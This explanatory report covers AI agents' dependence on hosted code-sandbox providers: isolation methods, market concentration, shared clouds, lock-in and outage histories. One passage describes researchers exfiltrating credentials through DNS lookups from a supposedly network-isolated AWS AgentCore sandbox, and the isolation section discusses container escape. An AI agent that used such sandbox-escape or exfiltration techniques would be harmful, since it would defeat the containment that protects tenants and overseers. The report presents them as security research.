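# AI agents' reliance on a few hosted sandbox providers: outages, compromise and oversight

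## What is agent execution infrastructure, and who runs it?

Agent execution infrastructure is the computers and services on which AI agents run the code they write. An agent is an AI model that works in a loop: it chooses an action, such as running a program, sees the result and chooses again. The model only produces text, so something else has to run the program. Since nobody has checked the program in advance, developers usually run it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with limited access to anything outside it. Many developers rent sandboxes from companies such as E2B, Modal and Daytona, or from a large cloud company, rather than build their own. A company that rents out sandboxes is an execution provider.

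Renting puts the agents of many unrelated customers on one company's machines, so a fault or break-in there could affect all of them at once. It also lets the provider, or a government acting through it, monitor agents and stop them. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of how governments might oversee AI models after training, lists cloud providers and agent platforms as possible intermediaries for this oversight. Ansari also notes that platform controls become less effective when people run openly available models on their own hardware. The question is whether dependence on execution providers does more to spread failures or to enable supervision, and whether society can have the supervision without the shared failures.

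### One task from start to finish

Suppose a shop owner gives an agent a spreadsheet of orders and asks which products sold worse this year than last. The model writes a short Python script to add up the rows. The agent software, which runs the loop and carries the model's output to its tools, sends a request over the internet to the execution provider's interface, with a key that identifies the paying customer.

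Daytona's *Architecture* describes what happens next at one provider. The request arrives at the control plane, the part of the service that creates, places, manages and deletes sandboxes. The control plane checks the key and the customer's permissions, and a component called the sandbox manager assigns the new sandbox to a machine, which Daytona calls a runner. Each runner regularly polls the control plane for jobs. The chosen runner picks this one up, fetches a disk image with Python already installed, and starts the sandbox. The runners make up the data plane, the machines on which the sandboxes run (Daytona calls it the "compute plane"). The two planes can fail separately, so a fault in the control plane may stop new sandboxes from starting while those already running carry on.

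Inside the sandbox, a program called a daemon runs the script and returns its output and logs. The agent software passes that text to the model. If the script crashed because half the dates were in the American format, the model writes a corrected version and the agent software sends it to the same sandbox. Once the totals look right, the model answers the shop owner.

The shop owner's sandbox probably shares a runner with others, since a runner hosts many sandboxes. Unless the customer uses a dedicated region, those sandboxes may belong to different tenants (customers whose workloads share a provider's machines).

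The script may also need a library for reading spreadsheets. To download it, the sandbox needs outbound access, which is permission to connect to the internet or other networks. Providers tend to grant this by default. E2B's *Internet access* describes sandboxes that can all reach the internet unless the customer switches that off or supplies a list of permitted destinations. Modal's *Networking and security* describes sandboxes that can connect to any public address by default but accept no incoming connections. Vercel, a company that hosts websites and web applications, also starts its sandboxes with unrestricted access. All three let a customer tighten the rules while the sandbox is running, for instance after the library has downloaded and before the script opens private data. If the customer keeps the defaults, code that an AI model has just written can contact almost any server in the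 world.

Customers can delete a sandbox with a single command or let a timer do it. E2B's timer runs for five minutes unless the customer sets another value, and by default it deletes the sandbox and everything in it. E2B's *Sandbox lifecycle* gives a limit of one hour of continuous running on the basic plan and 24 hours on the Pro plan. Customers can also pause a sandbox, which saves its files, memory and running processes so that the agent can later resume mid-task. E2B keeps paused sandboxes indefinitely. An execution provider can therefore hold an agent's half-finished work for months, which makes the customer more dependent on it than renting a processor for a few seconds would.

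### How providers keep sandboxes apart

How well a provider separates its tenants depends largely on how much of the operating system they share. The kernel matters most. It is the core of the operating system and controls memory, files and network connections. Programs use the kernel by making system calls, such as a request to open a file. An attacker who finds a kernel bug that a system call can trigger may be able to take over the machine and every sandbox on it.

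Containers are the lightest method. The host machine's kernel gives each container a separate view of processes, files and networks, and blocks some system calls, but all the containers on the machine share that kernel. It blocks only 44 calls, according to lecture notes from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL. The developers of gVisor, an alternative created by Google, describe a program in a container as "only one system call away from host compromise". They have a rival product to promote, but their point about the shared kernel is not in dispute.

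gVisor places a second, substitute kernel between the program and the host. This substitute, called the Sentry, runs as an ordinary application and reimplements Linux's system calls in Go, a programming language that rules out many common memory errors. When a program in the sandbox requests its own process number, the Sentry looks the number up in its own table and replies, and the host kernel never receives the call. Other requests do require the Sentry to make calls to the host, but only from a short permitted list. To break out, an attacker would have to exploit both the Sentry and the host kernel, which share no code. The price is compatibility: a program cannot use any Linux feature that gVisor's developers have not rebuilt.

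A virtual machine goes further and gives each sandbox its own complete kernel, with the processor's hardware enforcing the boundary. Ordinary virtual machines are slow to start and use a lot of memory. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes how engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) tried to combine strong isolation with low overhead. Their solution was the microVM, a virtual machine without the parts that short server tasks never use, such as support for displays and USB devices. Firecracker, the software that creates these microVMs, has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million for QEMU, a common older equivalent. According to Amazon Science's *How AWS’s Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020), one server can start up to 150 microVMs a second and run thousands at once. This density makes sandboxes cheap to rent, but it also means that a single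 machine can hold the work of many tenants.

The choice among these methods depends partly on memory use. gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents* argues that microVMs hold memory even while idle, while gVisor returns unused memory to the host. Among providers, E2B uses Firecracker, and Cloudflare, which runs a large network for delivering and protecting websites, also puts each sandbox in its own virtual machine. Modal offers both gVisor and virtual machines. Daytona's architecture page describes the separate views of processes and files that containers use. However, Superagent's *10 AI Code Sandboxes Compared*, a survey last updated on December 3, 2026, lists Daytona's newer version 2.0 as running persistent virtual machines.

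Even tenants with separate kernels share the physical processor. Neither gVisor nor a virtual machine by itself prevents side-channel attacks such as Spectre, in which one program infers another's secrets from traces the other program leaves in the processor. The tenants also share the control plane, and an intruder there could send commands to the runners without breaking any sandbox's isolation.

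Strong isolation also does not make up for a badly configured network rule. LogRocket, a software company whose blog compared fifteen sandbox platforms, describes a case involving AgentCore, an AWS service for agents that uses Firecracker. AgentCore had a mode advertised as having no external access, but sandboxes in that mode could still look up internet names through the domain name system. Researchers at the security firm BeyondTrust hid commands and replies in those lookups. Without breaking Firecracker's isolation, they then used the sandbox's overly broad permissions to read stored files containing personal data and credentials. AWS at first called the behaviour intended, but fixed it in April 2026.

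### The layers underneath

The shop owner's question passed through other companies besides the one that rented out the sandbox. E2B tells customers to bring their own model and agent software, and supplies only the machine on which the agent acts. That machine usually belongs to another company. According to E2B's *BYOC (Bring Your Own Cloud)*, its standard hosted service runs in a Google Cloud account. This makes Google the underlying cloud, the company whose machines the execution provider rents. Modal advertises a pool of capacity across several clouds.

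| Layer | What it supplied for the sales question | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The model that wrote the script | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Agent software | The loop, and the request for a sandbox | OpenAI's Agents SDK, LangChain |
| Execution provider | The control plane and the sandbox | E2B, Modal, Daytona |
| Underlying cloud | The physical machines, storage and network | Google Cloud, AWS |
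| Package registries | The disk image and the spreadsheet library | Docker Hub, the Python Package Index |
| Identity services | Proof of who may start or enter a sandbox | Auth0 |

If each of the six layers worked 99.9 per cent of the time and failed independently of the others, all six would be working together about 99.4 per cent of the time. In a 30-day month, at least one layer would be down for a little over four hours in total, compared with about 43 minutes for a single layer. These figures are only an illustration, and real systems depart from them in both directions. Some layers matter only at certain moments. Daytona, for example, copies a customer's base image from an outside registry into its own store when the customer first prepares it, so a later failure at Docker Hub should not stop sandboxes that start from the stored copy. The layers are also often not independent. If an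 execution provider and its identity service rent from the same cloud, one fault there can disable both, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

### Who supplies the sandboxes

E2B, Daytona and Modal are specialist firms. E2B and Daytona mainly sell sandboxes, while Modal also rents out graphics processors and general computing. Some of their customers test AI models for safety. Meridian Labs documents a package that lets Inspect, a program for evaluating AI models, run tests in Modal's sandboxes, so an outage at Modal could interrupt safety testing as well as commercial work. This part of the market changes quickly. The team behind Blaxel, another specialist, joined the AI infrastructure company Baseten in 2026 and launched a sandbox service there.

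Developer platforms and large clouds sell sandboxes as add-ons to services their customers already use. A developer who builds on Cloudflare starts a sandbox from inside a Worker, Cloudflare's unit of hosted code, and cannot easily move that setup to another provider. Vercel offers sandboxes alongside its hosting. AWS, Microsoft's Azure and Google also have their own services, so Google competes with E2B while hosting it. According to Superagent, an AWS session lasts 15 minutes by default and eight hours at most, while Google can keep a session's state for up to 14 days. How the business divides among these suppliers, and how much of it runs on the same few clouds, has to be measured.

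AI laboratories have entered the market by packaging the agent loop and code execution with their models. A developer who buys the whole package may never choose an execution provider. However, the newsletter writer crystalxtang reports in *Sandboxes* that Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents and OpenAI's Agents SDK both accept sandboxes from outside suppliers. In both products the loop runs outside the sandbox, so the sandbox only has to start when there is code to run. crystalxtang therefore expects the cost of switching between suppliers to approach zero. That is plausible for a script like the shop owner's, but less so for a paused sandbox that holds days of files and running programs in one company's format.

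Other organisations host some or all of their own sandbox infrastructure. E2B's enterprise customers can run sandboxes in their own cloud accounts, where files, logs and sandbox traffic then stay. They still depend on E2B to set up and monitor the machines, and E2B's *Run agents your security team can sign off on* notes that requests to the control plane still go to E2B. Full self-hosting removes that dependence. E2B publishes its infrastructure code under an open licence, so anyone with the staff to operate it can run the whole system on rented or owned machines. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, documents a testing platform where the operator of each deployment sets the default network restrictions. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes microVM sandboxes that run on a developer's own computer.

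Large customers have another reason to leave hosted providers. crystalxtang interviewed an AI search company that first used E2B to run short pieces of untrusted code. When its agents later needed longer sessions and saved state, the company replaced E2B with its own platform. E2B could no longer stop the company's agents, either through a failure or deliberately.

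## How concentrated is it?

There appear to be no independent estimates of market share for hosted sandboxes. The evidence consists of figures the companies publish about themselves, usually when they raise money, and technical documentation that shows where some of their machines are. It suggests that customers can choose among dozens of providers, but that many of these depend on the same clouds and isolation software.

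Reliance can be concentrated in three ways, and a failure spreads differently in each. Customers may depend on the same few sandbox providers. Providers that share no customers may rent from the same cloud. Providers on different clouds may still run the same software, so one flaw would expose them all.

### What the companies report

Modal looks like the largest of the specialists. Stanciuc (2026), in *Modal raises $750M at $15.75bn valuation as run rate tops $1bn*, reports that Modal's sandboxes alone bring in $300 million a year. A headline on Daytona's blog, *Dotfiles Insider*, gives the company's run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) as $100 million. Kahn (2026), in *Daytona, a startup building the ‘agentic cloud,’ valued at $1 billion*, reports the company's claim that this rate grew 25-fold between January and September. E2B advertises its number of sandbox starts rather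 than its revenue. All figures in the table come from company statements, and a dash means that these statements give no figure.

| Provider | Sandboxes started | Revenue run rate | Latest funding round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal | Close to 3 billion since 2023 | $300 million from sandboxes, over $1 billion in all | $750 million, October 2026 |
| E2B | More than 3 billion | – | $21 million, July 2025 |
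| Daytona | – | $100 million | $60 million, October 2026 |

The number of sandboxes started is a poor measure of dependence, because a sandbox that adds up one column counts the same as one that works all day. E2B's sign-up and download figures are even weaker measures. It advertises that 94 of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies, have "signed up", but a company can sign up without running anything important there. It also reports more than 15 million downloads a month of its software development kits, but automated build systems often download the same package repeatedly, so it is hard to infer the number of customers from that figure.

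Outside estimates are rough too. Sacra's *Modal Labs*, an analyst profile, estimates Modal's annualised revenue at $90 million in June 2025, but Chowdhry's *Modal Labs* cites a Reuters report of only about $60 million that September. Any share calculated from such numbers would also be out of date within months. Modal (2026) reported just over 1 billion sandbox launches in May, so about two-thirds of its total came in the following five months. E2B passed its first billion on June 3 and has since added two billion more.

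The customer lists are more informative. Daytona lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Meta, Cohere and the coding companies Cursor and Cognition, and Modal also lists Cognition. Meta appears to use all three specialists. Sacra names one of its research teams as a Modal customer, and Tizkova's *Where AI Agents Are Heading*, an E2B marketing post, says that Manus, an agent company Meta bought, runs on E2B. So some of the biggest buyers already spread their work across providers. But one provider may not be able to take over from another, since a company might train models on Daytona and run its finished product on Modal.

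Most of Daytona's business may be training. Nexithon Technologies' *Daytona's $1B Bet* (2026), an investment blog, attributes about 70 per cent of Daytona's revenue to post-training, the stage in which a model that has already learned from text practises tasks. If that is right, a Daytona failure would mainly affect AI laboratories and the data companies that serve them, and would have less effect on businesses that use agents daily. The blog gives no source for the figure, but Kahn also describes leading AI companies using Daytona for this kind of practice.

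Modal's sandbox revenue is about three times Daytona's total revenue, but this doesn't show either company's market share. The comparison leaves out E2B, Vercel, Cloudflare, the large clouds, and companies such as Fly.io, which rents out small virtual machines on which developers can build their own sandboxes. Intel Capital, a Fly.io investor, reports in *Fly.io Doubles Down on Computers for Agents with $25M* that the company has more than 37,000 customers, over 8,000 of them "agent-native". Sales figures also can't capture organisations that run sandboxes on their own machines.

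### An index, and what it misses

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so one firm with 50 per cent adds 2,500 points, while five firms with 10 per cent each add 500 between them. The American competition agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated under their 2023 merger guidelines.

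In a hypothetical market of ten execution providers of equal size, each has a 10 per cent share, so the index is 10 × 10², or 1,000, which suggests low concentration. But if eight of the ten rent all their machines from one cloud and the other two rent from another, the shares at the cloud layer are 80 and 20 per cent, and the index is 80² + 20², or 6,800. A customer who switched providers would have a good chance of staying on the same cloud without knowing it.

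Even the second calculation can understate the problem. Suppose the two providers on the smaller cloud keep their control planes on the larger one. The index stays at 6,800 because the sandboxes still run in the same places, but a failure of the larger cloud would stop 80 per cent of running sandboxes and prevent all ten providers from starting new ones. The index doesn't capture this because it uses market shares, which must add up to 100 per cent. Dependence can add up to more, since one sandbox may need several things to work at once. The index can also overstate the problem. If every provider spread its work evenly over five clouds and could run its control plane on any of them, the index would be 2,000, which is above the American threshold, but losing one cloud would remove only a fifth of the capacity.

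Official figures exist for the clouds themselves. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority finished an investigation of the cloud market in July 2025. It found that AWS and Microsoft each took between 30 and 40 per cent of what British customers spent on basic rented computing, while Google was third with 5 to 10 per cent. AWS and Microsoft alone therefore add between 1,800 and 3,200 points to the index. The authority also found that fewer than 1 per cent of customers switched cloud each year, and recommended that it should itself consider giving both companies "strategic market status", which would let it impose rules on their conduct.

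Those figures cover every kind of cloud customer in one country, so they cannot show where agents run. E2B, after all, rents from Google.

### Which clouds the providers rent

E2B hosts its sandboxes on Google Cloud, along with the encryption keys and stored data it manages for customers. Regions in America, Europe and Asia offer some protection against a local fault, but a failure across Google Cloud could make both running and paused sandboxes unavailable. Enterprise customers can use AWS or Azure instead if they run the sandboxes in their own cloud accounts.

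Modal is the least concentrated of the group by number of clouds. *AI cloud startup Modal raises $750M at $15.75B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that it rents from more than 20 cloud companies, and that customers' work can continue on the others if one has trouble. Sacra names AWS, Google Cloud and Oracle among Modal's providers.

However, Modal's documentation on data residency shows that part of the service is still centralised. Commands to a running sandbox go directly to it, wherever it is. Requests to create or end one go through Modal's control plane in the eastern United States, under a region label that Modal's *Region selection* uses for Virginia. An older page, *Geographic Latency*, places the control plane in "us-east-1", AWS's name for its Virginia region, though the control plane may have moved since. If that site failed, sandboxes already running on 20 clouds could continue,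 but nobody could start new ones.

Modal also stores logs, disk images and saved snapshots in the United States, even for sandboxes that run in Europe or Asia. An agent in Paris restarting from a snapshot depends on American storage. Customers can pay 1.15 to 1.75 times the normal price to tie a sandbox to a chosen region, but Modal then never moves it elsewhere, even when the region runs out of machines. Customers who do this to satisfy a privacy rule lose some of the protection that the 20 clouds offer.

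Vercel ran its sandboxes in a single region until August 2026, when it expanded to four: Washington, D.C., San Francisco, Cleveland and Paris (Codina Segura, Lienard and colleagues, 2026, *Vercel Sandbox is now globally available*). Washington remains the default. Customers on the paid Pro and Enterprise plans can name failover regions, where new sandboxes start if the main region is unavailable. Vercel's general list of regions pairs its code for Washington with AWS's us-east-1, so AWS probably hosts the sandboxes.

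Daytona's hosting is the hardest to identify. Its chief executive, Ivan Burazin, told Kahn that the company copies snapshots of ready-made machines onto servers' physical drives in advance, so a sandbox can start in 60 milliseconds. That suggests close control over particular servers. Nexithon Technologies goes further and describes capacity that Daytona "has to own". Neither account names a data centre or a cloud company, so a customer who wanted Daytona as a backup for E2B would have to ask whether the two share any underlying infrastructure.

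Smaller providers tend to run in fewer regions. Upstash, a database company, runs its sandbox product, Box, only in AWS's us-east-1 region for now, according to *The Best Sandbox Providers for AI Agents in 2026*, a comparison by Şahin, an Upstash engineer. All of Upstash Box is therefore in or around northern Virginia, as are Modal's control plane and Vercel's default region. They may be in different buildings and, in Modal's case, on a different cloud. Still, the area is more likely to be a single point of failure than any one sandbox company, and past outages there have revealed this kind of dependence.

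### Shared software

Vercel, Cloudflare, Fly.io, E2B and AWS itself all use Amazon's Firecracker, according to Şahin. An E2B sandbox therefore combines Google's machines with Amazon's software. Firecracker runs on the provider's own servers and does not need to contact Amazon, so using it does not expose E2B to an AWS outage. But all five companies are exposed to Firecracker's bugs. An attacker who found a way out of it could try the same method on each company, and each would have to install the fix separately.

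Some providers use other systems. Northflank, a broader hosting platform, combines gVisor, which Modal also offers, with two virtual machine systems, Kata and Cloud Hypervisor. But Firecracker relies on KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines, and Cloud Hypervisor usually does too. A flaw in KVM could therefore affect providers that chose different products to avoid a common weakness.

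A provider's own products may also share software. Vercel built its sandboxes on the system that already handled more than a million website builds a day, so a fault in that system could stop a customer's agents and prevent the customer from publishing a fix to its website.

Other dependencies become visible only when something goes wrong. In February 2024 GitHub, where most open-source developers publish their code, accidentally suspended E2B's entire open-source organisation. GitHub restored it, and E2B's company history calls the episode "a genuine mini heart attack". E2B relied on GitHub to distribute its software, a dependency that a diagram of cloud and sandbox providers would not have shown.

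The model provider can also be a shared component, even when customers of Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents use another company's sandboxes. flyingpenguin's *US Big Tech Agent Code Sandboxes Are Broken*, a critical blog post, describes this setup with virtual machines from AWS, which AWS markets as "self-hosted". Anthropic holds the session and the job queue. When it notifies the customer's AWS account of a job, a virtual machine starts, collects the job from Anthropic, runs the commands and returns the results. If the machine cannot reach Anthropic, it shuts down almost at once. Replacing AWS with any other supplier would therefore not keep the agent working during a failure at Anthropic.

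### What ties customers to a provider

For short, simple jobs, switching providers is easy. Şahin gives sample code for several providers, and most samples need only a few lines to start a sandbox and run a command. The function names differ, but a competent programmer or a coding agent could convert one version to another in an afternoon. The blogger pepicrft (2026) argues that sandbox companies have little left to compete on, since saving 200 milliseconds at startup hardly matters when the agent then works for ten minutes.

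Saved work ties customers more strongly to a provider. They can copy ordinary files to a new one, but only compatible software can restore the saved memory of a paused sandbox. A company with thousands of paused agents might have to let each finish its task, or restart it from its files, before leaving. Customers also need to rebuild and test ready-made disk images. crystalxtang also describes agents that increasingly use the sandbox's file system as their memory, and switching is likely to become harder for those agents.

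Integration with a provider's other products, such as Cloudflare's Workers, also makes switching harder. Vercel's sandboxes, for example, take their login details from the customer's existing Vercel project. Customers who stay with a provider can face migration work too. When Cloudflare released version 1.0 of its sandbox kit in September 2026, it dropped the built-in code interpreter and preview addresses, and developers who wanted them had to write their own.

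Contracts also affect concentration. E2B offers lower rates to customers who commit to at least a year of minimum usage. Large companies often have similar commitments to a cloud provider, and Sacra notes that they can spend the committed money on Modal through the provider's marketplace. This makes a specialist like Modal easier to try, but the customer's budget stays tied to AWS, Google or Microsoft.

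Open-source software is the main way for customers to avoid depending on a hosted provider. E2B's openly licensed system has the same programming interface in the hosted service, in customers' own cloud accounts and on private networks, so a customer can move without rewriting its agent. E2B's installation guide covers AWS and Google Cloud, and support for Azure and ordinary Linux machines is planned. A newer package, E2B Embed, runs the control plane and the sandboxes on one Linux server, which is enough for a small company or an emergency fallback. A customer with tens of thousands of sandboxes would need the full system.

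A company can also stop releasing its code as open source, as Daytona announced in a blog post headlined "Daytona is going closed source". Customers with a copy of the earlier open code can presumably keep using it, but they would have to find and fix new security flaws themselves.

### Whether competition solves the problem

The evidence that this market is competitive is fairly good. Şahin counts dozens of sellers, up from only a few a year earlier. Upstash has an interest in presenting the field as open to newcomers, but the funding rounds and overlapping customer lists also suggest that it is. None of the evidence shows that one or two execution providers run most of the world's agents. A provider that fails often should lose its simpler workloads quickly.

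Competition gives providers much less reason to avoid a shared cloud. Buyers can compare prices and start-up times, but they rarely see which cloud a provider runs on. Customers have to read a page about data residency to learn that Modal creates every sandbox through one American region, and Daytona does not name its host. A new company also has good reason to start in one popular cloud region, as Upstash did, because setup is quick and the region is close to its customers' other systems. Ten more companies like Upstash would lower the index for execution providers but make northern Virginia more important.

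The number of sellers may also shrink. crystalxtang predicts that the large clouds will absorb most simple sandbox work, the biggest customers will build their own systems, and only a handful of independent specialists will survive. Burazin disagrees. He told Kahn that the clouds take from 30 seconds to many minutes to start a virtual machine, and that to match Daytona they would practically have to create a new company internally. That argument was stronger before 2026. Google has since announced sandboxes for Cloud Run, and AWS has launched small virtual machines that start for a single job. If crystalxtang is right, the sandbox and cloud layers will partly merge, and a customer would depend on fewer companies but rely on one of them for nearly everything.

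One provider, Runloop, has already begun winding down. It specialised in sandboxes for coding agents and ran them on its own virtual machine software. It supported existing customers' moves to other providers only until November 13, 2026, and its migration guides cover Tensorlake, Freestyle and Modal.

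## What do the outage records show?

Sandbox providers have outages fairly often, usually lasting minutes or a few hours. When they give a cause, it is most often a change they made themselves. The longest outages began at the cloud companies the providers run on.

### E2B in January and June 2026

*Postmortem* (Valenta, 2026), by E2B's chief technology officer, gives an unusually full account of a failure at a sandbox provider. On January 13, 2026, E2B was rolling out a new version of its orchestrator, the software that manages its sandboxes. The rollout made a fault more likely in Nomad, a scheduling tool that decides which machine runs which program. Two programs on one machine cannot use the same network port, the numbered channel through which a program receives traffic, but Nomad kept producing plans that gave them the same port, rejecting those plans and trying again.

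The retries strained the processors, memory and disks of the control servers, which began to fail their health checks and restart. These servers elect a leader, and a majority of them (a quorum) must be available before the group can decide anything. With several restarting at once, E2B's group could not keep a leader or a quorum, so Nomad could not place new work. Consul, the directory that E2B's internal services use to find each other, also stopped routing traffic, so customers' agents could no longer interact properly with sandboxes that were already running.

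The timeline combines Valenta's account with readings from E2B's automatic monitor, which appear in E2B's *Incidents* (2026).

| Pacific time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4:31 p.m. | Management requests to sandboxes on one machine start to fail, and E2B stops placing new sandboxes there |
| 5:02 p.m. | Failures rise on several machines |
| 5:09 p.m. | The monitor marks the sandbox infrastructure as down |
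| 5:12 p.m. | New sandboxes fail to start, and running ones begin to malfunction |
| 5:22 p.m. | The monitor marks template builds (the preparation of ready-made disk images) as down |
| 5:35 p.m. | Sandboxes start again, but capacity is short |
| 5:42 p.m. | Most requests succeed |
| 5:46 p.m. | Service is back to normal |

Users reported the first signs. For the first half hour E2B's engineers treated the problem as a fault in a single machine, because it looked like one. They ended the outage by adding control servers until the group had a stable quorum, rebooting the failed ones and resubmitting the scheduling jobs. Paused sandboxes and templates survived intact. Valenta promised earlier warnings, spare capacity in the control plane and safer rollouts. The largest promise was failover between regions, so that losing one region's control plane would not affect the whole platform, but Valenta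 gave no date for it.

E2B (2026) traces its next full outage to a different cause, a password change on June 4. Staff replaced a database password directly in the live system but did not update the stored configuration from which E2B's tools rebuild that system, so a routine update on June 24 put the old password back. A change to a stored secret made every server behind E2B's programming interface restart at once, so they all loaded the wrong password and none could reach the database. For 29 minutes customers could not use the interface, start sandboxes or open the dashboard. A second region would have helped only if its servers did not read the same password. E2B restored the correct password and said it would introduce such changes gradually, with a health check at each step.

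E2B runs separate American, European and Asian regions, which keeps some faults from spreading. When a configuration change caused errors in connecting to paused American sandboxes, E2B reported no effect in the other two regions. But a regional fault still disrupts customers in that region. For about 1.7 hours on September 2, sandboxes in the American region started slowly or not at all, according to *Elevated error rates and slower sandbox start times* (2026) on IsDown, a website that collects companies' status notices.

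### AWS in October 2025

The AWS failure of October 19–20, 2025, began in DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. It affected the Northern Virginia region, us-east-1, where Modal runs its control plane, according to its documentation. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains the fault in detail.

Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns a numerical address. AWS updates those addresses automatically. One program draws up plans, and three independent copies of another program put them into effect. That night one copy was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was the newest, but that check was out of date by the time the copy reached DynamoDB's main address, so it overwrote a newer plan with an old one. Another copy, which had just finished applying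 the newer plan, then deleted old plans, including the one that had just come back into use. This left DynamoDB's name with no address. The automation could not repair the problem, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

The DNS fault began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time and AWS had corrected it by 2:25 a.m., but most of the outage came afterwards. AWS's server-management system keeps a lease on each physical machine and must renew it every few minutes, which requires the DynamoDB database. Leases had been expiring for more than two and a half hours when the database came back. The system then tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. Customers who asked for new servers got "insufficient capacity" errors, although the physical machines were there. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers eventually limited incoming requests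 and restarted parts of the management system, which had all its leases again by 5:28 a.m.

New servers then started without working network connections because the system that configures them was also backlogged. Automatic health checks marked these servers as faulty and removed capacity, some of it healthy, from the load balancers that spread traffic across machines. Engineers switched off this automatic removal at 9:36 a.m. Server launches were fully normal at 1:50 p.m., and the event ended at 2:20 p.m., after about fourteen and a half hours.

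Servers that had started before the fault kept running throughout. But AWS's services for running containers and short pieces of code had errors for most of the period, and some customers could not sign in. A few effects went beyond Virginia. Customers of Redshift, AWS's data-analysis service, could not use one type of login in any region for about an hour and a half, because the software always checked those logins in Virginia. AWS's support centre moved to another region as planned, but a connected system gave it invalid account data, which blocked legitimate customers from using it.

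Modal has the clearest record of damage among sandbox providers. Its *Some services are down* (2025) attributes failures that started at 12:12 a.m. Pacific time, 24 minutes after the DNS fault, to us-east-1. The notice lists ordinary computing jobs, GPU jobs, snapshot restores and three unnamed services, which may or may not include sandboxes. Errors fell at about 2:20 a.m., but by 9:18 a.m. many services were having problems again. Modal closed the incident at 4:30 p.m., more than two hours after AWS had finished recovering. Modal uses many clouds, but the fault in this one region still disrupted its services.

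E2B, which rents from Google, logged no problem with starting or running sandboxes that day. Some users could not reach its dashboard for over an hour, and template builds that used images from Docker Hub failed for about two hours. E2B attributed both problems to a provider's outage without naming the provider, but the timing fits AWS. The AWS outage also cut users off from ChatGPT and the AI search service Perplexity, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hours-long AWS outage takes numerous services offline* (2025). Any agents that people used through those products would also have been unreachable, wherever their code ran.

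### Faults that began with a supplier

Ten months later a cloud failure did reach E2B's sandboxes. On August 20, 2026, Google was doing planned maintenance on fibre-optic cables between its data centres in Oregon. According to Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2026), the work unexpectedly reduced network capacity, automatic rerouting failed, and traffic overloaded the remaining links. The congestion slowed the systems that keep copies of Google's data consistent, and failures followed in storage, identity checks and virtual machines. The incident lasted from 8:00 to 10:22 a.m. Pacific time.

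E2B's customers saw a milder version. IsDown's *Elevated error rates for sandbox operations* (2026) reproduces E2B's updates, which mention slow starts and failures in under 1 per cent of attempts to resume a paused sandbox. E2B posted its first notice at 9:25 a.m., 19 minutes before Google's. Its service began to recover at 10:23, a minute after Google restored capacity, but E2B did not identify Google as the cause until 10:51. Before then, it advised customers to retry failed requests. Retrying made sense for each customer, but Google's preliminary report listed cascading retries as one way the failure had spread.

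Sometimes the sandbox provider itself fails. On May 1, 2026, users of an AI product called Hatz AI began to get errors when it ran code. IsDown's *Elevated errors in code sandboxes* (2026) preserves the company's notices. After about half an hour, Hatz AI confirmed that the fault lay with its "upstream provider for code sandboxes". Half an hour later, that provider had a fix in place and errors were falling. The incident lasted about two hours. Hatz AI's engineers could report the problem but had to wait for the provider to fix it. The notices didn't identify the provider or any other products it had disrupted.

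An outage can also start at a supplier that is neither a cloud nor a sandbox company. On December 10, 2025, GPU jobs at Modal waited in a queue because of an outage at Tailscale, which connects machines over private networks. Modal's *Previous incidents* (2025) describes the incident in only one line, but it resembles GitHub's accidental suspension of E2B.

### Changes and databases at Modal

Modal's 2026 notices show how often a provider's own updates cause trouble. On February 20, a faulty change left some new containers and sandboxes stuck or producing errors. According to Modal's *A fraction of new containers are experiencing errors*, engineers fully reversed the change after 74 minutes. Their response then caused a smaller problem with similar symptoms for about 15 minutes. Some sandboxes started during the original fault may have had lingering problems, and Modal was still checking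 them hours after new containers were working normally.

On April 29, Modal changed how it enforces allowlists, which are customers' lists of permitted destinations. The update mistakenly blocked the connections customers use to run commands in a sandbox and reach its files. IsDown's *Some sandbox functionality is degraded when using CIDR allowlists* (2026) puts the disruption at 48 minutes. It affected only customers who had restricted their agents' outbound access.

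Other changes had simpler effects. On April 7, Modal reversed one that had interfered with starting containers, according to Modal's *Previous incidents* (2026). On November 10, it reversed another that had stopped some sandboxes from starting, according to a later version of Modal's *Previous incidents* (2026).

Databases are the other recurring cause. A database fault took down some of Modal's services on December 28, 2025, and its internal data stores failed on May 7–8, 2026. Pingoru's *Modal incident* (2026) shows that sandboxes did not start for 13 minutes on June 1, and that Modal again suspected a database. A control plane must record which sandboxes exist, who owns them and where they run. If it cannot read that record, it cannot safely place a new sandbox, even if it has idle machines. E2B's wrong password in June and AWS's missing address for DynamoDB had the same result as a broken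 database.

### Drone strikes, a power cut and redirected traffic

Physical damage takes longer to repair. At about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time on March 1, 2026, during the war between Iran and a US-Israeli coalition, objects struck an AWS data centre in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. Firefighters cut the power, including the generators, according to an AWS notice quoted by 404 Media. AWS confirmed the next day that drones had directly hit two of its sites in the Emirates and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged it too.

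AWS reported structural damage, power loss and, in some buildings, water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune (2026). It warned customers that recovery would be slow. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again later in March, and AWS's status page still listed services there as disrupted on March 24, according to w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026).

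Cloud companies divide a region into zones, groups of data centres with separate power and networks, so that an accident in one leaves the others working. Customers in the Emirates reported outages in two zones. Zones do not guard against war, because an attacker can choose to hit several of them. The main remedy was to move work to another region, which AWS helped customers do. None of these accounts mentions a sandbox provider among the customers affected.

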